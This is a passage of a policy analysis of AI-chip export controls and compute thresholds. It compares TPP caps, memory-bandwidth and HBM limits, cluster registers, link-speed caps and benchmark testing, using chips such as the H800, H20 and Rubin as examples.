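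TPP has a similar problem with new chips such as Rubin, whose TPP comes from its low-precision speeds. A cap of 12,000,000 TPP would allow 85 Rubins or 758 H100s. The Rubins would do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100s, but less than half as much 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who cannot make low-precision training work would therefore get much less from the Rubins.

Hawkins and Vuduc propose replacing FLOP counts with the amount of information that passes from a calculation's inputs to its outputs. An 8-bit multiplication takes in at most 16 bits of information, and TPP also counts it as 16, so the new measure would stay close to TPP for ordinary digital chips. It would give less credit to number formats that waste some of their bit patterns and to chips that make random errors. It would not solve the problem of memory and links, although Hawkins and Vuduc suggest the same approach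 could extend to them.

A threshold in total FLOP or FLOP/s also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the figure, using broad tests of what models can do at a given level of compute. Aarne and Petrie are less worried because the same advances also improve larger runs, so developers with the most compute should stay ahead. Their argument supports a threshold that moves with the leading models, but it doesn't help a government that wants to prevent access to one particular ability.

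### The case against bandwidth limits

The H800 is the main evidence against restricting interconnect bandwidth. IFP says Chinese firms could buy it for nearly seven months, and its slower NVLink did not limit the total FLOP/s they could assemble.

A large part of the problem was that the 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met both of its conditions. Nvidia could avoid it by falling short of either one, and chose the one that was easier to give up. If either condition had been enough, the H800 would have needed a licence for its speed. Adding a second measure weakens a rule if a chip must meet both conditions to be covered, and strengthens it if either is enough. The H800 is good evidence against requiring both conditions, but little evidence about rules that require only one.

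Manufacturers will also design chips to fit just under any limit, whether on speed, as the H20 showed, or on bandwidth. But the redesigns reduce performance by different amounts. For pre-training, the H20 lost 85% of the H100's useful speed, and the H800 lost perhaps a quarter in the eight-way example. The H20 lost no useful speed when writing long answers.

The limits on memory exempted HBM already packaged with a processor, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that several Taiwanese companies exploited this. They attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors with almost no TPP, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. Because the companies' revenues have returned to normal, the research firm SemiAnalysis judges that the practice has stopped.

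### Testing speed and memory bandwidth together

In its April 2025 paper, IFP asked the bureau to control chips used for inference and offered two ways to do it. One is to add memory bandwidth to the existing measures, TPP and performance density. The other is to require a licence for any data-centre chip that comes with HBM that would need a licence if sold separately.

The bandwidth version would cover the H20 if the limit were below 4 TB/s. IFP prefers this version because officials could adjust a single number. It has to be combined with a speed threshold, because ranking chips by bandwidth alone is also misleading. MUFG lists the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, with the same 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth as the H20 but about 12 times its TPP.

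A similar test could apply to clusters. Suppose a rule kept the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, added a limit of 2,540 TB/s of total memory bandwidth (equal to that of 758 H100s), and required a licence for any cluster above either limit.

| Chip | Most chips under the TPP limit | Most chips under the bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 758 | 758 |
| H200 | 758 | 529 |
| H20 | 5,067 | 635 |
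| B200 | about 300 | 317 |
| Rubin | 85 | 132 |

The second limit would cut the permitted number of H20s by seven-eighths and H200s by nearly a third. It would not affect Nvidia's newer chips, which are so fast at arithmetic that they reach the TPP limit first. It would also not further restrict the H800, which has ordinary memory bandwidth but slow links.

The HBM version would also cover the loosely assembled Taiwanese products. A bandwidth limit near the H20's 4,000 GB/s could miss them, because a processor with one or two stacks would fall well below it. But the HBM version would also cover some old, slow hardware. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, carries HBM2 with about 2.4 GB/s per square millimetre, just above the bureau's limit of 2, so a laboratory in China would need a licence to buy one.

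Gamers would hardly notice either version, because their graphics cards use cheaper memory instead of HBM. An RTX 4090 moves about 1 TB/s. The burden would fall on companies that buy memory-rich chips to run chatbots and other services but never train a large model.

### Registering clusters by memory

Owners only have to report what they have to a register, so its threshold can be lower than a licence threshold. Aarne and Petrie propose a register as part of a wider international system, in which a security processor on each AI chip could prove how the owner uses the chip. They argue that the threshold for data-centre chips could be comparatively low because a register is cheap to run and would make later oversight much easier if smaller clusters proved dangerous. A few multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep records for export control. Governments could still hide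 their own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie do not specify the metric, and total memory is one candidate. It has practical advantages over speed. According to AI Frontiers, three companies make 97% of HBM, so an official could check a cluster's memory against the records of very few suppliers. AI Frontiers also puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, so adding memory would be expensive for a chip maker.

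One server of eight H20s can hold V3, so a memory threshold low enough to catch everyone who runs a model that size would also register single servers in hospitals and universities. A high threshold would miss fast chips. If it were set at 61 TB, the memory of 758 H100s, a company could own 210 Rubins without registering, even though those Rubins have nearly two and a half times the TPP of the H100s.

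Developers can also move much of a model's training state into a server's ordinary memory, which a count of HBM would leave out. Including ordinary memory in the count would be worse, because companies use servers like those in the *FlashNext-RL* plan, four of which have over 8 TB of it between them, for databases.

Consumer graphics cards are harder for any register to handle. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, since intelligence agencies and inspectors would likely notice a government or large company stockpiling them for clusters. They suggest that a small tax on fast networking features could keep most new consumer cards unsuitable for large clusters at little cost to buyers.

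Splitting a training run among several sites also weakens any threshold that counts each cluster separately. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran describe suggested that officials might need to set thresholds ten times lower to account for work split among smaller rentals. For the November 2026 rule, that would mean 1,200,000 TPP, or 75 H100s, about the size of the 64-chip university group described earlier. The rule restricts only companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or embargoed countries, but cloud companies would have to monitor everyone's accounts to find them. Tang and Tran warn that researchers and start-ups could face more logging and identity checks. Other members expected well-chosen thresholds to stay narrow in scope, because ordinary research uses far less compute than a leading training run. Both views are plausible at 12,000,000 TPP, but the second is hard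 to defend at 1,200,000.

### Slow links between small groups of chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposals include fixed sets of chips, which the manufacturer would build to exchange data quickly only within each set. One set could run a model for users, but many sets together could not train a large model in the usual way. They draw their proposals mainly from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

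Training needs so much more network traffic than serving that it is easy to set a bandwidth cap between the two. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 KB/s of text. An eight-chip server in V3's training run sent up to 120 GB/s, three million times as much. A cap of 1 GB/s per server would leave the serving unaffected and slow V3's style of training about 120-fold.

A rule that also limited link speed would correct the TPP threshold's error for poorly linked chips, since a regulator could allow large numbers of them as long as the links stayed slow. Under such a rule, the H20 could be sold for serving with much less risk that a buyer would pre-train on it. But the chips could still generate answers for reinforcement learning, because that step needs almost no traffic between servers, and a developer could train on those answers elsewhere.

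Group size is the other difficulty, because a fixed group of chips big enough to serve the best models quickly is also big enough to train a respectable smaller one. Large models run best on large groups, such as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, which has a peak of 180 PFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, one rack could do 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

Scientists would bear much of the burden. Weather and fluid simulations pass data between many servers at every step, and universities train their own models on modest clusters, so both would need exempt hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready for use, and chips that companies already own would not have them.

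### Timing a standard job

A regulator could instead run the same job on every chip or cluster and set a threshold on the result. Supercomputer rankings already use measured speeds, but none of the proposals above does. Hawkins and Vuduc considered scoring hardware on a particular workload and concluded that comparing hardware requires an upper limit that does not depend on the application.

Testing chips on separate training and serving jobs could show where TPP overstates their performance and where it understates it. The H800 would score below the H100 when several chips share a model, and the H20 would score above the H100 when generating long answers. Part of the testing system already exists, because the January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory to check samples of each shipment to China.

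But small choices in the job's design would affect which chips pass. For example, the cache size the job assumes for each answer would determine whether an H20 beats an H100. Chip companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over that number, and the right value would change whenever developers found a better way to compress the cache.

Measured scores can also change with software. Better software did much to raise utilisation in Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE work, so a cluster could score below the threshold on the day of sale and above it months later. A manufacturer that wanted a low score could also ship slow software first and improve it after the sale. Peak figures avoid this problem because better software cannot push a chip beyond its peak.

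Testing would add expense and delay for every seller, especially small chip companies, which have fewer engineers to tune a benchmark and fewer sales to spread the cost over. Individual buyers would notice only if the test job were broad enough to include gaming cards.
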